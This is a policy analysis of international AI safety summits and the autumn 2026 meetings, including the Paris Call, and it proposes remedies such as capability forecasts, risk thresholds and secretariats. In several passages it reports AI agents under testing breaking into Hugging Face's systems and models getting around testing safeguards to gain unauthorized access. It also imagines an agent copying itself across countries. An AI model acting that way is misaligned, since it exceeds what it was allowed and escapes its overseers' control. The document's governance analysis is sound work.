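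Technical work also needs less agreement than a declaration does. Bengio's International AI Safety Report could include a finding that governments had objected to, while about 90 countries and organisations had to accept the New Delhi text. Testing needs even less agreement, since an institute and one company can begin without consulting anyone else.

Summits still help with this work by giving officials a deadline and a reason to ask for money, and by bringing together people who can authorise cooperation between institutes. Companies might have taken longer to publish their frameworks if the Paris summit had not been nine months away. But governments may stop once they have signed something. In a July 2026 update to their memo, Velasco and colleagues welcomed the growing number of countries in the series but warned that its informal organisation limited its long-term effect on policy.

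A summit's final text is an unreliable guide to its results. The research network from Seoul was described only vaguely but was running within six months, while the ministers' plan for risk thresholds had a deadline but led to no agreed thresholds in Paris. One likely reason is that the institutes' staff could build the network as part of their normal work.

A better way to judge a summit is to check a year later whether anyone with a budget and access to the models is working on what it started. It also matters whether they would have done the work without the summit. The New Delhi summit deserves no credit for the tests of Mythos, for example, because the British institute was already testing frontier models. The Trusted AI Commons, the collection of testing tools that came out of New Delhi, is a fairer basis for judging that summit. By February 2027, it should be clear who maintains the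 collection and whether any institute uses it.

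## Do meetings called after an accident do better than scheduled ones?

Governments fix the dates of the AI summits without knowing what AI will be able to do by then. In autumn 2026 they also held several meetings because something had already gone wrong. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Laurence's *L'IA va-t-elle trop vite ?* reported that other incidents involving systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were soon under study. It added that such incidents show that AI's new abilities can create situations that are hard to foresee, not that AI in general is escaping human control.

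World leaders talked about AI much more that September. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told Goldberg, host of the podcast *Global Dispatches*, that 135 countries had mentioned AI in their speeches to the UN General Assembly, compared with close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Gill attributed the concern to the incidents. His count is a rough measure, because a leader who mentions AI may want more of it, and Gill was about to help run an AI summit. Company heads had also spent the month asking for rules. But mentions had almost tripled in a year, and the incidents are the most obvious explanation.

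### The Security Council, 23 September

Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to call a meeting on AI. The Council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The speakers therefore represented both the developer whose agents had caused the July break-in and the company they had broken into. People worried about loss of control had no such case to point to at Bletchley.

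ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, concluded that the companies were saying that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them". Wood had argued this in 2023, and the executives he had doubted were now arguing it too. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned that leading models had shown abilities nobody had anticipated, which was another of Wood's points.

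The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, which no AI summit can do. But the United States and China can each veto them. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against a technology "clique" that would force countries to take sides. A binding resolution was therefore very unlikely.

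Britain took on the follow-up, and Miliband promised to make control of AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (2026) reported that by 1 December the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had asked the AI Security Institute to work with industry on new international standards and had created a committee of ministers on AI that he would chair. A year before the G20 leaders were due to meet, he also warned of a danger from next-generation systems, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human guidance.

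### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland led the second response, a joint statement issued in New York at the start of the same week. The signatories said that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). No declaration from the summit series had cited such an incident as evidence. The signatories wanted developers of the most advanced models to have transparent safety procedures, mandatory tests before release, and independent evaluations, but they did not ask companies to stop or slow down. They also wanted governments to share more information about serious incidents.

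Their most ambitious idea was an international institution that would set standards, help verify them, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would agree in advance which abilities were dangerous, and testers would look for them. If testers found one, governments would meet at once instead of waiting for the next scheduled summit. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, personally favoured a body inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency, though he left its exact form open.

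The signatories promised only to "explore" the Norwegian and Finnish idea, which is a weaker commitment than the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, which had a deadline. But the Seoul plan had no permanent body to carry it out, and the Norwegian and Finnish idea would provide one if it were put into practice.

The Future of Life Institute thought the approach too slow. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), welcomed the week's calls for coordination but wanted every country to act immediately. He called for licences before companies develop or release a model, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, a halt to AI systems that improve themselves, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A single government could begin most of this without waiting for a new institution. But a small country that excluded a leading developer might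 lose useful products without much changing the developer's behaviour, so his plan also depends on countries with large markets acting together.

A country could sign without wanting to lead. When reporters asked Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was taking a leading role internationally, he pointed to domestic measures, including proposed rules for chatbots. He also mentioned $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. The chatbot rules concern products people already use, but Bengio's research may help with later systems.

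France, which had convened the Security Council, was not among the first to sign the Call for Control. Seven weeks later it produced its own text.

### The Paris Call, 9 November

President Macron convened about 50 people in Paris and by video. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, officials from the UN and the OECD, executives from seven companies, and researchers including Bengio. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the meeting as a continuation of talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June. Those talks came before the July break-in, so the accident can't fully explain what happened in Paris.

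The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), went online at 8.35 that evening. Ten companies had signed it, but only seven had taken part in the meeting. Officials had therefore almost certainly agreed the wording in advance, as they did before the 2025 summit. The signatories said they were building on earlier work, including the companies' Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control, but they did not mention Macron's own summit of February 2025.

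The signatories made promises in three areas. First, governments, developers and researchers would create a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Testers would look especially at cyber attacks, at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and at loss of control. They would draw on the existing network of AI safety institutes, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, and collect them in a public repository. This would help a government without its own testers. An official comparing two models now has to read two companies' reports, which may describe different tests.

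Second, the signatories would strengthen early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control. They would also study a special mechanism for international cooperation. Governments planned to open confidential channels where people inside companies could report systemic risks without fear of retaliation. Whistleblowers matter because a company's engineers may work with a model for months, while an outside tester sees it for a few days or weeks. Whistleblowers also provide some protection if executives are blind to risk, as Wood expected them to be.

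Third, developers agreed to tell the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, build in ways to interrupt them, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments would clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

A company can keep the promise about interruption while it runs a model only on its own computers, provided somebody notices the problem in time. Once it has published the model's weights, it can no longer cut the model off, because anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy. Mistral, one of the signatories, has published the weights of many of its models. It could still promise to shut down its own service, but that would not stop the copies.

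| Promise in the Paris Call | Who must act | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation | Governments, developers, researchers | See whether they publish one and whether testers use it |
| Public repository of results | All signatories | Look for each new model in the repository |
| Warnings about serious incidents | All signatories | Difficult, since an unreported incident may stay secret |
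| Ways to interrupt a model | Developers | Ask independent experts to watch a drill |
| Access for independent experts | Developers | Ask the experts what they could see, and when |
| Clear liability for large-scale harm | Governments | Look for a new law or official guidance |

Most of these promises are more specific than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, and an outsider could check several of them. But the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) pointed out. Without a timetable, a company could still be preparing its first interruption drill in 2029 and deny that it had broken its promise.

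### Who signed, and when

Six states signed at first: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies that signed were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), four civil society groups also signed, including LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The text, and in practice the Call for Control, remained open to new signatories, so the counts for each depend on the date.

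| Text | Date of count | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | 23 September 2026 | 20 countries |
| Call for Control | 24 September 2026 | 22 countries |
| Call for Control | 20 November 2026 | 32 states and the European Commission |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups |
| Paris Call | 20 November 2026 | 17 states and 10 AI developers |

The number of states supporting the Paris Call nearly tripled in eleven days, but no more developers joined. The September counts come from Karadeglija and Aguirre, and the later counts from Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

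The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call on 9 November. Bessent had taken part in the discussion, so the American government knew what it was declining. Google and Meta had signed the White House's voluntary accord six weeks earlier, which suggests that they do not object to voluntary promises in general. If Google builds the next model that can evade its operators, it will have made no promise under the Paris Call to warn other governments.

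Britain also took part but was not among the first six. Burnham offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would raise the subject at the G20. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* listed Japan among the first supporters, but the Canadian prime minister's office did not.

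### The missing limits

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the Paris Call is too weak. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, the central gap is that the signatories agreed on no shared risk limits.

In an invented example, testers find that a new model can break into a small company's network in three attempts out of ten. Under the Paris Call, they would publish what they safely could in the standard format. One developer's safety framework might set the limit at two successes out of ten, and another's might allow five. With the same test result, the first developer would hold its model back and the second would release its model. The signatories would be well informed about the danger but would have no agreed basis for objecting to the release.

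There is a reasonable case for starting with measurement. Governments can't enforce a shared limit if their institutes test the same model in different ways and get different answers, and in early 2026 the institutes' methods still differed. The Seoul ministers had also tried to start with limits, without success. But the case would be much stronger if the signatories had said when they would move on to setting limits.

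Macron made a modest claim for his work that week. In an interview quoted in Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), he said France and its partners were creating "the beginning" of regulation for frontier AI. This partly concedes CeSIA's point, because that regulation still needs limits.

He described a separate charter under which AI companies were to accept the principle that a model be audited and certified before children used it. This is a much stronger condition than publishing test results, because a model can fail certification. The harm to children is familiar and has victims, and most parents would support a check. No equivalent condition protects the public from a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

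Florian Martin-Bariteau, a legal scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the contents of the Paris Call, but he thought nobody would follow up on it. He told Global News that without regulators "it will never work", because voluntary standards had failed before. Mistral's missing safety framework is a good example. Government investment also complicates supervision. Canada and Cohere both signed the Paris Call, and Canada had just announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, so it would own part of the company or at least have a large interest in its success.

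### Dublin, 13 November

Four days after the Paris Call, the leaders of the 27 EU countries met in Dublin for their first summit devoted to AI. The meeting was informal, and nobody expected a major decision. They heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 and warned of profound risks to humanity. They also heard from Arthur Mensch of Mistral, who wanted speed, money and closer coordination between governments.

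Most of the concrete proposals supported Mensch's side of the discussion. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called for faster adoption of AI and promised a plan for Europe's "technological sovereignty", which she said would need at least €500 billion. Macron said Europe had no time to lose and should invest more and decide faster, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026). António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, gave opportunities and risks equal weight.

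European leaders had some reason to spend less time on new safety rules, because the AI Act already gave the Commission power to test and restrict models. Their fear of depending on American or Chinese companies was also reasonable. Still, the shift in tone within a week is striking. Leaders were worried about both an accident and falling behind, but the second worry had money committed to it. Boursorama's *IA* (2026) reported that Mistral had even treated the American companies' calls to slow down as a tactic to protect their lead. A government that agrees with Mistral will expect caution to leave it behind.

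### Bridgetown, 23 November

The UN and Barbados planned a broader meeting. Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, were to host about 150 participants in Bridgetown and online, including ministers from Norway and Finland, AI executives and heads of safety institutes. The United States was sending a senior diplomat, and the organisers also expected Chinese experts. The agenda excluded military uses and had two roundtables, one on managing risk and the other on access to AI, inclusion and language.

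Guterres had already asked governments in September for a shared framework for managing AI risks, backed by credible, independent oversight. Gill said it might include comparable evaluations, common terms, shared lessons from serious incidents and near misses, stronger national testing, and safeguards that outsiders can verify. Countries might insure against the remaining risks or prepare for some of them to occur.

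The organisers planned calls to action and pledges, not a negotiated text. Gill said the framework was neither a treaty nor regulation, because countries would make different choices and the UN did not want to impose a single model. He called Bridgetown a starting point and said its ideas could be turned into action at the UN's second global dialogue in May 2027, the Geneva summit in June and the G20 summit in Manchester in December.

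Letting each government choose its own pledge has practical advantages. Officials can spend a day comparing how they test models instead of negotiating wording, the United States can attend without accepting the global governance it opposes, and no participant can weaken another's pledge. The drawback is that the easiest pledge is to support work the government was already doing.

Gill accepted that frontier models were dangerous, but argued that risks also arise wherever people use AI without adequate safeguards, accountability or an understanding of local conditions. A country that builds no frontier models can still suffer a cyber attack by one. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. An alert from the Paris signatories would be of little use to a government with no team to receive it.

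This is a better reason for a wide agenda than attracting investors. But a wide agenda also risks making the most severe dangers one topic among many, as happened in New Delhi. The Bridgetown plan limited that risk by keeping to two roundtables and giving one to evaluations and incidents.

### Did fear correct the old failures?

The questions drawn from Wood's list give mixed answers for these meetings.

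| Failure mode | Evidence from autumn 2026 | Improvement on New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Projections of today's AI | Plans to test for loss of control; a proposed body to respond when models cross thresholds | Considerable |
| Happy talk | Specific dangers in both calls, but mostly investment in Dublin | Considerable, outside Dublin |
| Virtue signalling | Identifiable actions, with no timetable | Some |
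| Blindness to the upside | Large sums for European technology, but no shared goal such as ending a disease | Little |
| Trust in company assurances | Promises of outside testing, whistleblower channels and clearer liability, with no penalties | Some |
| Weak global engagement | Growing lists of states, but no American or Chinese signature on either call at first | Mixed |
| Too little faith in government | British standards work and a committee of ministers; no new law | Some |

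The entry on global engagement is mixed because both powers had signed the New Delhi text, which required almost nothing of them. Fewer governments signed the autumn texts, though these were more substantive.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from fear, because other conditions had also changed. By autumn the models were more capable than in February, Macron had begun talks with the companies in June, and executives were openly asking for common standards. The July break-in probably did the most to change what governments were willing to put in writing. They could now cite a recent case of AI agents breaking into real systems, so officials who objected to the wording could no longer dismiss the risk as speculative.

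Fear also makes governments focus on the last accident. Incident alerts and shutdown mechanisms suit an AI agent that breaks into a website, because its operators can stop it and the victim can repair the damage. They would do much less to stop a person who has already copied instructions for a biological weapon. The Paris signatories included biological dangers in their testing plans, but they set no limit on release, and only such a limit would keep a model that can provide such instructions from the public.

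Diplomats have so far responded to the accident faster than legislators. A French bill would require about 15,000 organisations to follow cybersecurity rules and report incidents within 24 hours. The most critical organisations would face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. Members of parliament had widened the bill to cover software publishers, which might include companies that develop AI tools. The EU's deadline for such a law was October 2024, but the National Assembly took the bill off its agenda in October 2026, the day before the debate and a month before Macron invited countries to improve their incident reporting.

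## What must a summit do to avoid these failures?

A summit can produce specific promises without a recent accident to frighten the participants, but only if the host plans for them. Each of Wood's seven failure modes has a remedy that doesn't require a treaty, which matters because Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) called a global treaty on AI "a distant dream". But every remedy has drawbacks and will meet some resistance.

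| Failure mode | Remedy | Who is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Projections of today's AI | A forecast before the host fixes the agenda; risk thresholds with agreed responses | Officials who want an early programme; governments with leading developers |
| Happy talk | A protected session on severe risks | Guests who come to announce investments |
| Virtue signalling | Checkable commitments | Governments that want freedom to change course |
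| Blindness to the upside | One large shared goal with a budget | Finance ministries |
| Trust in company assurances | Independent experts who question companies in session | Companies |
| Weak global engagement | A small negotiating group beside a wide forum | Countries outside the small group |
| Too little faith in government | Officials who work between summits | Hosts who want a free hand |

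### The Nuclear Security Summits

Governments have tried several of these remedies before. In 2009 President Barack Obama called for a four-year effort to secure the world's vulnerable nuclear material, so that terrorists could not get enough of it to build a bomb. Leaders from about 50 countries then met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016.

The leaders issued cautious joint texts, much like the AI declarations, but each government could also bring its own promise, which diplomats called a "house gift". It might promise to return bomb-usable uranium to the country that had supplied it, convert a research reactor to safer fuel, or ratify a treaty. From 2012, groups of countries also brought joint promises, or "gift baskets". A government could join a basket on smuggling and ignore the rest, so countries didn't have to weaken a promise to make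 it acceptable to 50 delegations. At the next summit, governments reported what they had done.

At the 2010 nuclear security summit, Ukraine promised to give up all its highly enriched uranium by the next summit, and the last shipment left in March 2012, days before the leaders met in Seoul. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, found that governments had by then kept about 80% of their promises from 2010. In 2016 the White House counted more than 260 national promises from the first three summits and said governments had carried out nearly three-quarters of them. Obama told the final summit that governments had removed or secured all the bomb-usable material at more than 50 sites in 30 countries, a total of more than 3.8 tons, enough for over 150 nuclear weapons.

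Downs and colleagues' warning about easy promises applies here too. Governments chose their own promises and mostly reported on their own progress. The United States had also been removing such material for years before 2010. But a shipment of uranium is hard to fake, and the timing of Ukraine's shipment suggests that the deadline mattered.

Russia's withdrawal damaged the nuclear security summits more than any broken promise did, because Russia had the world's largest stock of bomb-usable material. Its relations with the United States collapsed after it annexed Crimea in 2014. Later that year it announced that it would not attend the 2016 summit, complaining that a limited group of states was trying to instruct international organisations. The summits also dealt mainly with civilian material, although armed forces held more than four-fifths of the world's stock. AI summits could repeat that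 omission by leaving out the models that companies use internally or supply to armed forces.

AI hosts can copy most of the procedure, including national promises, joint promises by willing groups, and reports at the next meeting. They could also copy the ending, when the leaders agreed on action plans for five international bodies and about 40 countries set up a contact group to keep their officials meeting.

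Progress is much harder to measure with AI than with uranium. An inspector can weigh uranium, states own or license nearly all of it, and a country that has shipped away its last kilogram has fulfilled its promise. Companies hold most frontier models, anyone with the weights can easily copy them, and a model's measured abilities depend on the test. Governments also learn little from testing one model about the model that replaces it six months later. Promises made at AI summits therefore have to be about things outsiders can count, such as days of access to a model before its release or incident reports sent on time, and companies have to keep those promises again with each new model.

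### Preparing for systems that do not exist yet

A host should commission a forecast of AI capabilities about a year before the summit, before it sets the agenda. Forecasters would estimate how likely it is that a developer will have a model with each of a dozen specific abilities before the following summit. One such ability is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The host would promise in advance to discuss every ability with a median forecast of, for example, at least 10%. Since the length of tasks AI can complete may grow 16-fold between New Delhi and Geneva, the forecasters would repeat the forecast three months before the summit opens, and the host would keep one session free for anything that had changed.

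Forecasters have erred in both directions, so the host should also score their forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, which counts an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast, so lower scores are better. If an ability appears by the forecast date, a forecaster who gave it a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, and one who gave it 70% scores 0.09. A dozen questions make a small sample, so the first scores would partly reflect luck, but after several summits hosts would have some idea of whose warnings deserve attention.

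The forecast would be cheap. The delay it causes would be a bigger problem, because officials want to tell guests early what a summit is about. Companies might also object, since good forecasters would ask about models still in training.

Risk thresholds would settle in advance what governments do when an AI system gains an ability that was forecast. Governments would choose a test, decide which result counts as crossing the threshold, and agree on the next steps. At first, these could be modest, such as requiring the developer to repeat the test in front of outsiders, inform the other governments within three days, and delay the release until ministers have talked. Agreement is easier in advance because nobody knows which country's company will cross the threshold first. Once an American or Chinese model has crossed it, that country's government has a national champion to defend.

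Test results also depend partly on chance. In the earlier invented example, one developer held back any model that broke into a small company's network in at least two of ten attempts. Suppose that the attempts are independent, and that governments want to stop models that succeed 30% of the time but allow those that succeed 10% of the time.

| Number of attempts | Successes needed to stop the model | Chance of wrongly stopping a 10% model | Chance of wrongly allowing a 30% model |
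|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 15% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2% | 0.9% |

A test with ten attempts produces both kinds of mistake too often to justify delaying a valuable product. A hundred attempts would nearly eliminate these mistakes, but governments would have to pay for the extra testing before they could expect companies to accept the results. The government with the leading developer would still have the most to lose.

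### Making time for severe risks

A host could reserve half a day, or a quarter of a two-day summit, for severe risks so that optimistic talk doesn't fill the programme. The host would agree not to shorten this session without the consent of the previous and next hosts. The ministers responsible for AI would attend in person, and nobody could announce an investment during the session.

The Dutch hosts of the 2014 nuclear summit used a good format for such a session, showing leaders short films about a fictional terrorist plot involving nuclear material and asking them to choose a response. Ministers at an AI summit could respond to a scenario in which an AI agent has copied itself onto computers in four countries. Giving each minister ten minutes to decide whom to call would quickly show whether her government has a contact for such an incident.

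Some executives would stay away from a summit that gave them less time on stage. Governments without frontier developers could reasonably object that their own priority, access to AI, had no protected time, and the host could respond by reserving a second half-day for it. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* raises a broader objection. It expresses the hope that Geneva will end "polarised debates about doom or blind acceleration" and turn to practical uses. But participants don't need to believe in doom to take part in an exercise about whom to call.

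Independent experts could question the companies during part of the protected session. Each company would send its safety framework and latest test results a month ahead to three or four specialists with no financial interest in any developer. The specialists would ask each company which of the company's own limits its newest model had come closest to, who could have stopped the release, and what had changed in the framework since the last summit. They would then publish the answers and list any questions the company had refused to answer.

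Companies would object to revealing security weaknesses and trade secrets in front of their rivals. A closed session with only the specialists would address much of this concern. Finding specialists who don't depend on the companies for work is harder. A summit host also can't compel anyone to answer, though a parliament often can, so a company with an embarrassing record might decline the invitation.

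### Rewriting one promise

Suppose a draft declaration includes the sentence "We support appropriate testing of advanced AI models." The table shows how to turn it into a checkable commitment with a consequence for breaking it. This version is illustrative, and no government has proposed it.

| Part | Vague version | Rewritten version | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "We" | Every company that sells frontier models to a participating government | A company may say that its model is not a frontier model |
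| Action | "Support appropriate testing" | Give an AI safety institute from another country 30 working days with each new model before release | A rival could release its model first |
| Date | None | For every model released after 1 January 2028 | Some institutes will not have enough staff by then |
| Verifier | None | The institute, which publishes the number of days it had and what it could not test | Governments may not want foreigners to examine their best models |
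| Consequence | None | Participating governments do not buy the model until the institute has finished | Armed forces will want an exemption |

The companies' objection to the delay is serious. Thirty working days is six weeks, and if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in that time. Companies might therefore ask for the rule to begin only after a certain number of their rivals have signed.

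Governments would object most to the foreign verifier. The White House has already tried to keep new models from British testers until its own agencies had seen them, so it would probably insist that an American institute do the testing. China would probably want a Chinese institute to test its companies' models. Each government would then be checking companies whose success it wants. As a compromise, each country's own institute could run the tests with an observer from another country.

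Governments can apply this consequence relatively easily because they usually control what they buy. It would worry a company with large public contracts but have little effect on one that sells mostly to private customers. A broad exemption for the armed forces would weaken it further, since they may be the customers most eager for a new model.

If negotiators satisfied every objector by cutting access from thirty days to ten, using a tester from the company's own country, and adding a military exemption, the promise would be much weaker. But outsiders could still check whether the company gave ten days of access, because the promise would still be more specific than "appropriate testing".

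DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) observed that the New Delhi summit had created no means of enforcement, and said governments still had to decide whether global norms would be voluntary, binding or a mixture. The rewritten promise is one possible answer. A company could choose whether to accept it, but would lose government sales if it accepted and then did not comply.

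### A small group beside a wide forum

About 90 delegations are too many to negotiate promises like this one. Velasco and colleagues addressed this problem in their memo, published a week before the Paris summit. They considered three possible subjects for the series. The summits could deal only with governing the most advanced AI, which might seem too negative. They could also cover the benefits of those systems. Or they could include other AI topics, as France was doing, but this would bring in many more companies and might draw the summits into disputes over issues such as social media.

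They recommended two tracks. In Track 1, a core group of countries would negotiate on advanced AI with the leading companies present. In Track 2, a wider group would discuss how AI could serve the public, and the host would set the agenda. Countries would qualify for Track 1 through published criteria, such as their AI capabilities, their legal power over leading developers, and their expertise. The proposed list had 16 members, including the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and the EU. If each member has a one-in-twenty chance of blocking a clause, as in the earlier calculation, the clause has a 44% chance of surviving with 16 members and a 1% chance with 88.

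Countries outside Track 1 would have good reason to complain. The list has no African or Latin American country, although Kenya belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. It also leaves out Switzerland. Under the proposal, only Track 1 members could host a summit, so Switzerland would have had to join before it could offer Geneva. That rule fits badly with the memo's advice to favour neutral venues. Velasco and colleagues suggested reviewing the criteria regularly, which would at least give excluded countries a way in.

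The companies' place in Track 1 is also open to dispute. Velasco and colleagues wanted companies included because they build the systems, and suggested observer status if only countries could be members. Two of the memo's 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind and others belonged to institutes in Beijing and Shanghai. According to the memo, not all 30 agreed with every recommendation. Observer status seems the better choice, because companies could then explain what is technically possible and answer questions without voting on their own obligations.

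A small group would still include the United States and China, the two governments most likely to block each other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes how far apart they had moved by July. Gift baskets would help because the other members could make a joint promise and let the two join later.

The UN's Global Dialogue is already a wide forum. More than 60 ministers attended its first meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. A small group could present its draft there and answer questions before finishing it. This would add months to the work, and some governments would use the time to weaken the text. But others would be more likely to adopt rules they had helped shape.

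A wide forum is also the natural place to correct the neglect of AI's potential benefits. Countries that can't agree on limits for frontier models might still agree to fund a joint effort to cure one neglected disease, with a budget and a date for reviewing progress. Finance ministries would object to paying for research that also helps countries that contribute nothing. But such a project would come closer to what Wood wanted than more data centre announcements would.

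### Officials who work between summits

Somebody needs to follow up on a summit's promises after the ministers go home. A small team could call a ministry three months later, ask to see its draft rules, and tell the next host if there were none. Velasco and colleagues compared three ways of organising a secretariat, the office that does this work.

| Type of secretariat | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
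|---|---|---|---|
| Light coordination | The host does most of the work, perhaps with the previous and next hosts | Cheap and flexible | Knowledge is easily lost |
| Hybrid | A small permanent team works with staff chosen by each host | Continuity without a large bureaucracy | Needs regular funding |
| Formal secretariat | A permanent, independent office runs the process | Best able to track promises | Slow to set up; governments may distrust the body that houses it |

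They preferred the hybrid because a formal secretariat at the OECD, for example, might put off China, which is not a member. Leaders might also lose interest if an office made the main decisions, since they had put effort into the early summits partly because they could shape them.

Their other recommendations would help this team. Three successive hosts would plan an agenda together for several years. Countries would bid two years ahead to host, and the summit would rotate between regions. Ministers and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits to check earlier promises and discuss new AI abilities. These extra meetings would have drawbacks, including more travel and the risk of giving uninvited countries second-class status.

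Under the memo's timetable, governments would choose the next three hosts and begin setting up a secretariat within six months, then settle membership and handover procedures within a year. In their July 2026 update, seventeen months after the memo, Velasco and colleagues welcomed the announcement of hosts up to 2028, which was the easiest recommendation for governments to accept. But hosts still controlled the agenda and the secretariat was still ad hoc, so the update repeated the call for two tracks, a lasting secretariat and technical meetings.

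Outsiders can do some of this work without waiting for governments. After the New Delhi summit, the nonprofit Partnership on AI promised to track past and future summit commitments and report how far governments and companies had carried them out. Its *Building Momentum* also announced regular calls with experts, starting in spring 2026, to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts.

A public tracker would make it harder for the next host to forget what the last one promised. But Partnership on AI cannot examine private models or order ministries to answer its questions. Technology companies founded it in 2016, so its findings about those companies would be more credible if a second organisation checked its work. It can also track only what governments have written down, and of the strongest clauses in the five summit texts compared earlier, only the Seoul ministers' promise on risk thresholds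 had a date.

### Geneva, June 2027

The Swiss plans include some of these remedies. The summit's motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and neither of its two priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, is devoted to severe risks. But the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the plan should stay "sufficiently open to accommodate developments in a rapidly evolving field". A capability forecast would help officials decide how to adapt it. It is too late to commission one a year before the summit, but forecasters could finish a short one by February 2027 and update it in May.

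Switzerland has also barred sponsors' money from affecting the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). This helps protect against unwarranted optimism, though an executive can still influence a host who badly wants him to attend. The summit is expected to cost nearly 6 million francs, which Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) described as modest compared with earlier summits. A small budget puts less pressure on the host to justify the expense with investment announcements, but leaves less money for follow-up work or for delegates from poorer countries.

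The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate to lead the preparations. She ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025, so she knows how to keep many governments committed to a long technical project. Her announced tasks are to shape the summit, attract important participants and encourage possible initiatives, but they do not include checking afterwards whether anyone kept their promises. Extending her appointment until the 2028 summit would be an inexpensive way to begin a secretariat. The Swiss president has already said that Switzerland looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the next host, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

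Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state. This will reduce press coverage and may make it harder to settle disputes that only a president can resolve. But ministers produced the more specific text in Seoul, and they are more likely than leaders to sit through a half-day exercise.

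Swiss politicians disagree about how ambitious the summit should be. Albert Rösti, whose ministry leads the preparations, told an industry meeting in September that he wanted a joint declaration for governments to develop further in the Emirates. He also wanted to keep regulation to a minimum and let companies set their own standards for trustworthy use. He saw the American companies' decision to slow down as a good sign, reasoning that a company whose product does serious damage also ruins its reputation, but Wood warned against this kind of trust in companies.

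In October, members of every group in the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit and seek verifiable results. One of them, the Green politician Gerhard Andrey, argued in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* in November for independent testing and for an international basis for managing extreme risks, as there is for nuclear energy and large banks. He suggested that Switzerland's national cybersecurity test institute could do for AI what the country's Spiez laboratory does for chemical and biological hazards.

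Andrey also reported that the government now recommended accepting a motion from all the parliamentary groups that called for more ambition and the money to pay for it. He supports the motion, so he may be too optimistic about the government's change of position. Still, the motion gives officials a domestic reason to add a session on severe risks. No earlier host seems to have had such a reason from its own parliament.

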